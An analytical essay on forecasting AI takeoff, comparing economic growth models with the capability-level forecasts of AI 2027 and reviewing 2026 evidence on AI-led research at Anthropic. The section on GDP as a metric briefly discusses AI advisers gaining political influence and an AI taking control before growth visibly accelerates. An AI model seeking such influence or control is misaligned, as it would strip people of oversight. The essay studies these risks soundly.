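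Yudkowsky also raised the obvious objection that a forecaster who is free to invent hidden quantities can reach almost any answer. Anyone can count transistors, but nobody has measured how difficult chips are to improve. Although deeper relations may be more stable, they are usually harder to measure.

The growth models of AI research keep Jones's relation between research effort and progress, and change only where the researchers come from. No one can test this approach on an AI takeoff yet, but economic history includes earlier changes in the pace of growth, and two economists have tried to fit models that span them.

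### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's doubling times for hunters, farmers and industry come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), which uses 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that period, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates, assuming that income per person changed little. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones that drew on genetic evidence.

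Hanson assumed that each mode of growth has its own constant rate. A fast-growing mode may be too small to notice at first, but it eventually overtakes the slower one and determines how fast the whole economy grows. A sum of four such modes fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. Hanson preferred a version with three modes and an error of 1.7%, in which transitions can be sharp or gradual. In that version, the transition from hunting to farming was sharp, which makes sense because both needed the same land. The transition from farming to industry was much more gradual because each helped the other grow.

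Hanson predicted the next growth mode by assuming that the transition to it would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode had grown roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before, if we count the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. A similar jump from industry would produce an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing was less clear. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the new mode should already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with brain growth gave 2072, and another way of counting doublings gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

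This forecast relies on three past transitions, one of which wasn't a change in economic output. It also depends on which version of the model we use. The same reasoning applied to the version with four modes gives a doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. That version fits the data almost as well, so we can't use the data to decide which forecast to believe.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data from before 1900. The sum of four modes predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the transition to industry forty years later than it did when fitted to the full data. These are respectable results, but the Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900. A forecaster in 1700 would have had no data on industrial growth, and only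 one earlier economic transition to guess its speed from.

She might have done better by looking at small parts of the economy. Hanson noted that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. By the late twentieth century the whole economy was also doubling about every 15 years. But journals are much easier to pick out in hindsight, because many activities grow faster than the economy for a while. Hanson acknowledged that almost all of them slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them.

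### Roodman's single curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one equation to gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form it is

growth rate of Y = s Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP, and B describes how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The scale of this effect is s, and δ covers steady gains or losses that don't depend on size. The shocks allow for events such as an epidemic that delays an important invention, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single path.

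Roodman's preferred estimate of B was 0.55, so each doubling of output makes the first term about 46% larger. When that term dominates, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. A larger economy has more people to think of ideas and more resources to invest, so it grows faster.

In this model, the Industrial Revolution was not a change of regime. Growth sped up because the economy had become larger, which had been speeding up growth for thousands of years. If Roodman's equation is right, an AI takeoff might not be a change of regime either, and the second premise of the argument against extrapolation would be false.

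The equation has a finite-time singularity. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which gross world product becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, and quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the fit is evidence that the current pattern will break down, but it does not show what will replace it. Growth could even turn into collapse, as it did when Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, and output shot upwards and then fell to zero.

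Besides predicting infinite output, the model fits some of the historical data poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher in the range that the model predicted from the previous observation, and since 1960 it has been progressively lower. Random shocks would not produce such long runs of errors in one direction. So the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt, and recent growth has been slower, than a single smooth curve allows.

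Similar curves have also given very different dates for the singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population data. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), Johansen and Sornette used population, economic output and financial indices. Hanson fitted a similar curve to compare with his growth modes, and its average error was 10%.

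| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population | 13 November 2026 |
| Hanson, 2000 | World output | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2000 | Population, output and financial indices | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Roodman, De Long's output series to 2000 | World output | 2022 (median) |
| Roodman, preferred series to 2000 | World output | 2031 (median) |
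| Roodman, preferred series to 2019 | World output | 2047 (median) |

The last two rows use the same method and differ only in where the data end. Adding nineteen years of data made the median date sixteen years later, so the predicted singularity was almost as far away in 2019 as it had been in 2000.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Neither model represents a lasting slowdown well. In Hanson's model, the fastest mode makes up a growing share of the total, so growth can only speed up. With the parameters he preferred, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures it doubled. Roodman's equation can produce a few decades of slow growth, but only through a run of bad luck.

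A better explanation is that people stopped having more children as they became richer, so more output no longer meant more people to think of ideas. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that this is why growth accelerated for ten thousand years, while income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the past 150 years.

The fall in birth rates is a real example of the problem Lucas warned about. A curve fitted to output before the fall describes people who had more children as their incomes rose, and it failed when they stopped doing so. But Jones's relation between researchers and ideas may have held throughout. If so, growth economists already have a model that works across one change of regime.

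The evidence for Jones's model isn't clear-cut. Roodman noted that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a roughly steady rate. Defenders of the model can answer that a growing share of people went into research, but that share cannot keep growing forever.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) and *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also offer a rival account of the slowdown, finding that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If an index of productivity rises by two points a year, it grows by 2% when it stands at 100 but only 1% when it reaches 200. A falling growth rate, such as the one in American productivity since the 1970s, would then need no special explanation. The additive model also gives more useful long-term forecasts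 than the exponential one. But to fit the distant past, Philippon had to let the yearly gain increase around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The model could forecast well for decades without giving any indication of when the next increase will come.

### Extending the models to AI

If AI can do people's work, the old feedback from output to population could return in a new form, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews what growth theory predicts in this case. It defines explosive growth as world output rising to at least 30% above its previous peak within a year.

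The standard argument depends on what happens when every input doubles. Suppose AI can do every job, and that doubling the number of machines and workers doubles output as long as technology stays the same. Doubling research effort also improves technology. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate for the American economy that implies an improvement of about 25%. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold when inputs double, which pays for a further increase in inputs of more than double, and growth accelerates. It would still accelerate if doubling the machines and workers raised output by only a little over 60%, since 1.6 times 1.25 is 2. (The returns to research are only 0.32 here, far below the threshold of 1 for a software intelligence explosion, because the economy can also build more machines and chips.)

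Erdil and Besiroglu found that nearly all the standard models predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers across most or all tasks. Yet they gave only about even odds of explosive growth this century, even if such AI is developed. One of their main reasons was that economists have not seen the models work under such conditions.

I think this caution is right, although the fall in birth rates has already tested part of the theory. That fall changed the number of workers, so it can't show whether an AI counts as a worker. That it does is an assumption in the models, and a doubtful one for AI that still can't do some tasks.

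### Which evidence counts

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether economic history is the right evidence for forecasting AI. Hanson favours what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the new one. To predict when you will finish your Christmas shopping, for example, it is better to remember when you finished last year than to imagine each trip to the shops. For AI, he used the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as the past cases. He expected the next transition to change the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly", and to take a few years at most.

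Hanson also distrusts theories that nobody has tested on familiar cases. Plausible mechanisms for an intelligence explosion are easy to invent, and we have no experience of superhuman AI to show which ones are wrong. He would therefore use concepts that have already worked where data are plentiful.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano relies on a related idea, that progress is usually continuous. An AI that could transform the economy would probably come after slightly worse AIs, which would already be worth a lot of money. Growth should therefore rise noticeably before it becomes extreme. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than world output has ever grown.

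Yudkowsky argued that the most relevant evidence is about minds rather than economies. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, but the practical difference is much more than fourfold, and no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. Evolution also did not need exponentially more time for each improvement; the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. By contrast, all the technological progress in recorded history came from people with essentially the same brains. Economic data therefore hold constant the underlying intelligence that AI developers are trying to change.

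Yudkowsky's best reply to the outside view is that people disagree about which past cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, while Hanson chose farming and industry. Another commentator chose predictions that a new world was about to arrive, all of which had been wrong. Each choice gives a different forecast, and the outside view provides no way to decide between them. The outside view works well for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's. He expected it to work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another.

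Hanson answered a related criticism, that his model of machine workers ignored the possibility of better minds. He said leaving a factor out of a model does not mean treating it as negligible, since every model has to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought leaving out better minds would make the forecasts predictably too low. He conceded that his own evidence supported only a vague prediction that progress would be much faster, with no figures for economic growth.

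Someone who shares Christiano's view can reply that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science. Their descendants could have become much better at it fairly quickly because nothing had pushed them in that direction before. But AI companies select for useful work at every stage, so AI is likely to improve in smaller steps. The success of language models partly supports this reply, since companies earned a great deal of money from them well before AI could do all of a researcher's work.

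The two kinds of evidence mostly concern different claims. Hanson's growth modes are evidence about the pace of growth, but they don't show what people in a new mode could do that their predecessors could not. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a moderate change in a brain can lead to a qualitative change in performance. But this is a single case, the change took millions of years, and its effect on economic output came only much later.

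### Decisive changes before GDP moves

That delay is central to Daniel Kokotajlo's objection, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that even an accurate forecast of world output might be useless as a warning. Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI. New AI abilities would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but different abilities might cause each, and they might take effect at different speeds.

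For example, an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought would be too expensive for most jobs, so it would hardly affect GDP. A government or company might still pay for a few copies to advise it on strategy, and those copies could gain a lot of political influence. Accelerating the whole economy would take longer, since companies would have to design products, test them and build factories.

Kokotajlo pointed to European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and other societies would have found this very hard to reverse. Yet world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Its growth did not pick up much until around 1850, so a forecaster who waited for GDP to accelerate would have recognized the change about 150 years late.

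He accepted that the comparison is imperfect and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. He claimed only that the two dates could easily be far apart. This also weakens Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Growth could follow that pattern even if an AI had already taken control.

Official statistics could also miss some of the change. Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether statisticians might be slow to include new products or might leave out free services, but they thought such errors were unlikely to hide explosive growth. By one estimate, counting free online content would have raised annual growth in the United States by only 0.03 percentage points between 1995 and 2014. Better statistics wouldn't answer Kokotajlo's objection, however, because in his scenarios GDP is measured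 correctly but changes too late.

### Whether fast growth would last

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that even a real acceleration in AI progress would not show that an intelligence explosion was coming. The acceleration would have to continue until AIs were many times more intelligent than people. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who extrapolated from the middle of that rise would have gone badly wrong. (Ord's result that measurements over a finite period can't establish a singularity is a mathematical version of the same point.)

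Thorstad gave several reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical resources are limited. Exponential growth in computing power has also produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. He concluded that the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary, and that its defenders have not provided the extraordinary evidence it needs.

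His evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong, but it does not show that progress would slow if AIs did the research. Between 1971 and 2014, researchers kept Moore's law going even though their productivity fell 18-fold. They must therefore have put in about 18 times as much effort, which is just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. That gives returns to research of about 5, far above 1. (These are returns to hardware research, which needs expensive factories, so they tell us little about software.)

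The argument from linear gains depends on the choice of measure, as the comparison of Elo ratings with odds showed. Thorstad's more general challenge is harder to answer. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He asks those who predict enormous growth in intelligence to say what they are measuring, and why having so much of it would give an AI extraordinary powers.

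How extraordinary explosive growth would be depends on which period of the past we compare it with. Growth of 30% a year seems wildly implausible judged by the past 150 years alone, but Roodman's equation, fitted to the past twelve thousand years, implies that it is almost inevitable. Thorstad is right that people who predict explosive growth must do more than extend a curve, but the choice of a low starting probability also needs a defence.

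### What past data can still do

Past data can provide base rates, even for a change that has never happened. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that electricity, cars, aircraft and computers all transformed people's lives, yet economic growth per person in the richest countries stayed at around 2% a year. A forecaster who knows only that AI is an important new technology should therefore not expect explosive growth. To expect it, she needs a reason to think AI differs from these earlier technologies, such as its potential to replace labour in general.

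Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated a base rate for bottlenecks. In the past, one bottleneck on the scale of the fall in birth rates appeared for about every 30-fold acceleration in growth. At that rate, there is about a 40% chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times as fast as today. They then lowered this estimate because land and energy appear to leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold.

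Data can also rule out some parameter values. Yudkowsky proposed that forecasters write down models of how progress depends on effort, then check which ones contradict history. For example, the claim that exponentially growing effort can only produce linear progress is false for computer chips, which improved exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than the spending on them. Someone who still makes this claim about AI software would have to explain why software is different. For AI software, the published ranges for r in Tadepalli's comparison run from 0.4 to 3.6. These ranges make values such as 0.05 or 20 hard to defend, but they don't settle whether progress would accelerate.

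Finally, modellers can use history to detect a wrong model before they rely on it. They can fit it to data from before a known change and see how well it predicts what happened next, as Hanson did with the data up to 1900. Sometimes they can detect the error without holding any data back. When Roodman fitted his equation to output per person instead of total output, the median simulation reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

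## How capability-level models time the steps between levels

No one has data from an AI takeoff, including forecasters who use capability-level models. These forecasters break takeoff into smaller steps and ask what an AI would still have to learn at each step and how much work that would take.

### From two abilities to a range of outcomes

In an early analysis of this kind, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) examined how much more capable than people AI could become, and how quickly. He treated intelligence as skill in predicting which actions will achieve one's goals, and used psychologists' studies of human experts to find out what that skill consists of.

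He split expertise into two abilities, pattern recognition and mental simulation. Pattern recognition lets an experienced firefighter see a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. Experts use mental simulation when a situation is unfamiliar. Before an awkward rescue, for example, the firefighter imagines attaching the harness in several places and works out which would injure the person.

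For each ability, Sotala asked how much room there is above the human level. His evidence on simulation came from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events. Its best amateurs, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Sotala reports that they were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other contestants were 100 days ahead, even though most of the questions were outside the fields they knew well. If some people can forecast so much better than others, most people are probably far from the limit.

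The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence had argued that extra intelligence soon stops improving predictions, because uncertainty grows quickly the further ahead one looks. Sotala accepted that prediction has limits, but replied that this doesn't show that people are close to them, or that an AI would take long to get from below the human level to above it.

Pattern recognition depends on feedback. Weather forecasters become very good because they find out every day whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out and may not improve much with long experience. This suggests that AI will master work with quick, clear feedback first. Later forecasts follow this order by placing coding, which a computer can test, before choosing experiments. But we can't work out from this order how many months separate the two.

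Sotala found no meaningful lower bound on the time that AI would need to become superhuman. In the abstract of his first draft, he said that AI might plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. He left those time scales out of the revised abstract, and he concludes only that rapid gains cannot be ruled out. A takeoff of a week or of fifty years would fit that conclusion equally well. To get a date, a forecaster also needs end points precise enough to recognise and an estimate of how fast the work between them would go.

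### The four levels of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to supply both in April 2025, in the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They defined four levels:

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding involved in AI research as well as the company's best coder and finishes tasks 30 times as fast. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers.
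- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same conditions on speed and numbers, but it can do the whole of the best researcher's job, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the company's median researcher. The distances are logarithmic, so if the best is worth five median researchers, this AI is worth 25 of the best.
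- An **artificial superintelligence** is twice as far above the best human professional as the best is above the median one, at every cognitive task.

The first three definitions cover cost and speed as well as skill. An AI that coded as well as anyone but ran too slowly, or cost too much to run in the required numbers, would not count as a superhuman coder. Cheaper computation alone could make it one. So an AI can reach one of these levels without any qualitative change in performance, although the forecasters chose the levels partly to capture such changes.

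### From years of human work to months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years human researchers would need on their own with a fixed stock of chips, then used the progress multiplier to account for AI help.

| Step | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
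| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

More than a century of human work thus fits into about a year. If the coder arrives in March 2027, as the forecast assumes, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. (The three median times add up to only nine months. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, which makes the median of the total longer than the total of the medians.)

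The second step, from an AI that matches the company's best researcher to a superintelligent researcher, shows how the method works above the human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers would have done the equivalent of ten years' work, at the 2025 rate, by the time an AI matched the company's median researcher. They guessed that people would need five more years to build an AI that matched the best, which would multiply total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. By definition, the gap between the best researcher and the superintelligent one is twice the gap between the median and the best. Total research therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, to 22.5 years and then to 33.75. That takes another 18.75 years, which they rounded to 19.

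At a constant multiplier of 25, those 19 years would take nine months, and at 250 they would take about four weeks. In the forecast, the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each equal piece of progress, so the work averages about 64 times the speed of human research and the step takes three and a half months. About three-quarters of that time is spent on the first half of the work, when the AIs are least able to help, so an error in the starting multiplier changes the result more than an equal percentage error in the final one.

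The estimate is very sensitive to the guess of five years, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% interval of 1 to 25. With one year, total research grows from 10 to 11, and two more increases of 10% take only 2.3 years. With 25 years, it grows from 10 to 35, and the next step takes almost four centuries. In calendar time, the forecast's interval of 2.3 to 380 years of human work becomes roughly two weeks to six years. (The forecast gives 56 years as the upper end. This looks like a misprint for 5.6, since the matching date elsewhere in the forecast is 2034.)

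Even this range is too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation of their forecast. One of their methods gave a range of 8 to 139 for the superhuman researcher's multiplier. The 19 years of work would take eleven months if that multiplier were 8 and the next level's were 80, but less than three weeks if they were 139 and 1,390.

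### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected superhuman coders to make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole only about five times as fast. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to decide what to try next. The coders would help by letting the company

- give all its compute to the most urgent project for a while (1.5 to 3 times as fast),
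- run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times),
- waste less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2 times), and
- test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).

However, copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Together these guesses gave a multiplier of 5.8, and the forecasters settled on 5.

The same method gave the superhuman AI researcher a multiplier of 417. They thought that was too high and used two survey-based methods instead. In one, they imagined every researcher working 30 times as fast with the same chips. They estimated that this would speed up research only sevenfold, because each researcher would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Having thirty times as many workers would triple that, and making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. Shared blind spots would then roughly halve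 the result, leaving a multiplier of 26. The other method gave 24.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the factor of 2.5, which the forecasters derived from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Discarding the figure of 417 also casts some doubt on the coder's multiplier of 5, since the same kind of breakdown produced both. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that this was a reason to choose a lower multiplier. With a starting multiplier of 2, the four years of human work between the coder and the researcher would take about nine months instead of five.

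There is even less evidence for the steps above the human level. The eight friends estimated that better research taste alone would make a company of its best researchers progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, its multiplier is 10 times that of an AI matching the best human, or 250. This assumes that gains in skill speed up research as much above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland defended the assumption by pointing out that the best researchers are far ahead of the merely good ones, with no sign of levelling off near the top. That is a reason to expect some room above the best human, but it doesn't show how much.

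No one will ever be able to check the human-only times for these steps, because nobody will have human researchers spend 19 years on a task that AIs can do in months. Observers of a real takeoff would see only the calendar time. If the second step took three and a half months, that could be 19 years of human work done at 64 times human speed, or two years of human work done at seven times human speed. The observed dates could show that the forecast was wrong, but a match would not confirm its estimates of the human-only time and the speedup.

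Another problem is that the multiplier compares AIs with people doing the same research. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that AIs might eventually make discoveries that people never could, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The human-only time for such a discovery is infinite, and so is the multiplier. They weren't sure how to handle this, and suggested reading a very large multiplier as roughly an average over fields in which it is a thousand and fields in which it is infinite. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier therefore fails at a qualitative change in performance, at least when the change takes AI beyond what any number of people could do.

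### The growth equation inside the forecast

The calculation for the second step assumes that each doubling of total research multiplies the value of an AI's labour by a fixed factor. This closely resembles the constant-returns assumption in a growth model, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say they took it in a very similar form from Davidson. In their median guesses, research grows by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings, while the multiplier rises about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. This implies an r of about 4, compared with Davidson's estimate of 1.2.

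Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the gap to how each side counts new abilities. Davidson mainly measured efficiency, by asking how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015. An alternative is to measure how much more compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match an AI from 2025. That figure could be far larger, because old methods may scale very badly to new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would not play as well as the best chess programs even after studying for billions of years. They therefore consider Davidson's factor of two for new abilities much too small.

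They are probably right that a measure of efficiency misses something important, but they based the figure of 4 on a guess rather than a measurement. They guessed that people would need five years to get from an AI that matches the median researcher to one that matches the best. If the guess were ten years, r would be about 2.3. Their forecast therefore depends on a growth equation, as Davidson and Houlden's does, but the quantity that grows is the quality of an AI researcher, and the data are much poorer.

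### What changed in December 2025

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses equations more explicitly. In the earlier forecast, forecasters had to choose a human-only time for the first step and a multiplier for each level. In the new model, one set of formulas calculates the multiplier at every moment from the project's compute, its human staff and the abilities of its AIs. The levels are points on the resulting curve. The first level is now the automated coder, which need not work 30 times as fast as people.

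The new model has separate variables for coding and research taste, and it includes the growth of compute, which the earlier forecast left out. It also treats compute for experiments as an explicit input. The earlier forecast allowed for a shortage of this compute only in the guesses behind its multipliers. Once AIs do all the research, better coding helps less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. In the fastest takeoffs, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of the multiplier quicker than the last. Whether this happens depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

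With the earlier forecast's median settings, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median settings, and no help from coding or extra compute, each takes 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took four months, the next two would take 2.8 and 2 months under the old settings, and 4.8 and 5.8 months under the new ones. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as before.

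Much of the difference comes from a new estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters based it on how fast AIs have moved through the human range on various other measures. This is better than deriving the estimate from a guess, but research taste may not improve the way more easily measured skills do.

With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy, and because AI companies could turn to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo trusts the model less to predict the speed of takeoff than to predict when the automated coder will arrive.

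### Naming the obstacle

If both kinds of model contain growth equations, it may seem pointless to name levels at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland recommend capability levels as a complement to economic models fitted to past data. They are wary of relying too strongly on mathematical models to predict qualitative changes in performance, though they still find such models very informative. Their own treatment of the first step, from coder to researcher, shows what the levels add. They did not fit a curve to it, but considered what might stand in the way:

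| What the first superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Skills that new training tasks could teach at no greater cost in compute | 25% | 2 years (1–4) |
| Skills that would take much more compute to teach | 30% | about 5 years (2–15) |
| Something that needs a scientific advance, such as learning from far less data | 30% | about 5 years (2–15) |

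A critic can change one row and see how the forecast changes. Suppose she is certain that the step needs a scientific advance. With the forecast's multipliers, five years of human work would take about six months, and the interval would run from two and a half months to a year and a half. If she also thinks that coders would hardly speed up that kind of science, she can lower the multiplier for this step alone. In a growth model with a single r, she would have to change the returns to all research. The December 2025 model uses smooth curves and also has no obvious way to represent this kind of disagreement.

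The levels also describe things that people could observe directly, unlike an r of 1.2. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. That would be enough agents to meet the coder's definition at a laboratory with up to a thousand researchers. The definition also requires each agent to finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, which is harder to establish but which a laboratory could test.

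Levels are easy to use in decisions because they refer to jobs. A government could require an outside inspection before a company lets AIs choose all its experiments, and a forecast for that level would suggest how soon the inspectors need to be ready. The danger is that everyone then waits for the level to be reached before acting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, whose argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

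### Abilities that arrive out of order

A superhuman coder has to be good at every kind of coding in AI research, and a superhuman researcher has to be good at everything the best researcher does. If abilities advance unevenly, an AI could be far better than people at most of the work for years and still not qualify. When it did qualify, the last ability it gained might make little difference to the pace of research.

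Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes Claude's abilities as very uneven. In one test, the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to the report, however, large gaps remained when Claude had to use judgement to choose goals.

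Anthropic also tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between the two models is more informative, and it was far smaller than the improvement in making code faster.

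Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for some unevenness. Their first superhuman coder has some research taste, perhaps about as much as a researcher at the company's 25th percentile, and it might already be a superhuman researcher. Their multiplier also rises gradually between levels, so most of a speed-up can come before the AI reaches the next level. But they attach each multiplier to a level, and an AI with a different mix of skills could speed up research just as much. One of their own arguments supports this. Even if writing and running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI could not speed that up at all, an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress, because researchers would learn more from each one. Such an AI might reach a multiplier of 5 without being a superhuman coder.

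### One laboratory in 2026

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on how automation affects the pace of research. On 17 September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

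Claude also did most of the measuring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was. An outsider would want human raters to repeat some of this work. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index only shows who does the work and doesn't measure how fast research goes.

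Growth in the share of work that Claude leads does not translate directly into speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no human time and everything else had gone on as before, the staff would have finished the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of only about 35%. Some of the work might also have done little to speed up research. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that would have taken a person an estimated four years, but Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise.

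The best evidence on speed came from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (Diario Popular, 2026) reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to data on training and compute and to the scores of unreleased models. METR used the company's own index of benchmark scores to estimate that Claude's abilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other sources of uncertainty.

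METR's central estimate is just under a doubling, but the data cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR found that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Researchers were using Claude mainly as an assistant, which fits the arithmetic above. Since 26% of the work could not account for most of a doubling, the rest must have come largely from help with work that people still directed.

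These results suggest that AI use made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, if it caused 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about half of progress comes from extra training compute, which AI researchers do not speed up. On that assumption, software progress alone went about 2.4 times as fast. The true progress multiplier is probably somewhat higher, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. It would still be well below the 5 that the forecast gives to a superhuman coder. This is expected, since the laboratory does not yet have such a coder.

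The estimates that staff gave were much higher than METR's:

| Measure at Anthropic | Date | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff estimates of their own output, compared with no AI (median of 130) | March 2026 | 4 times |
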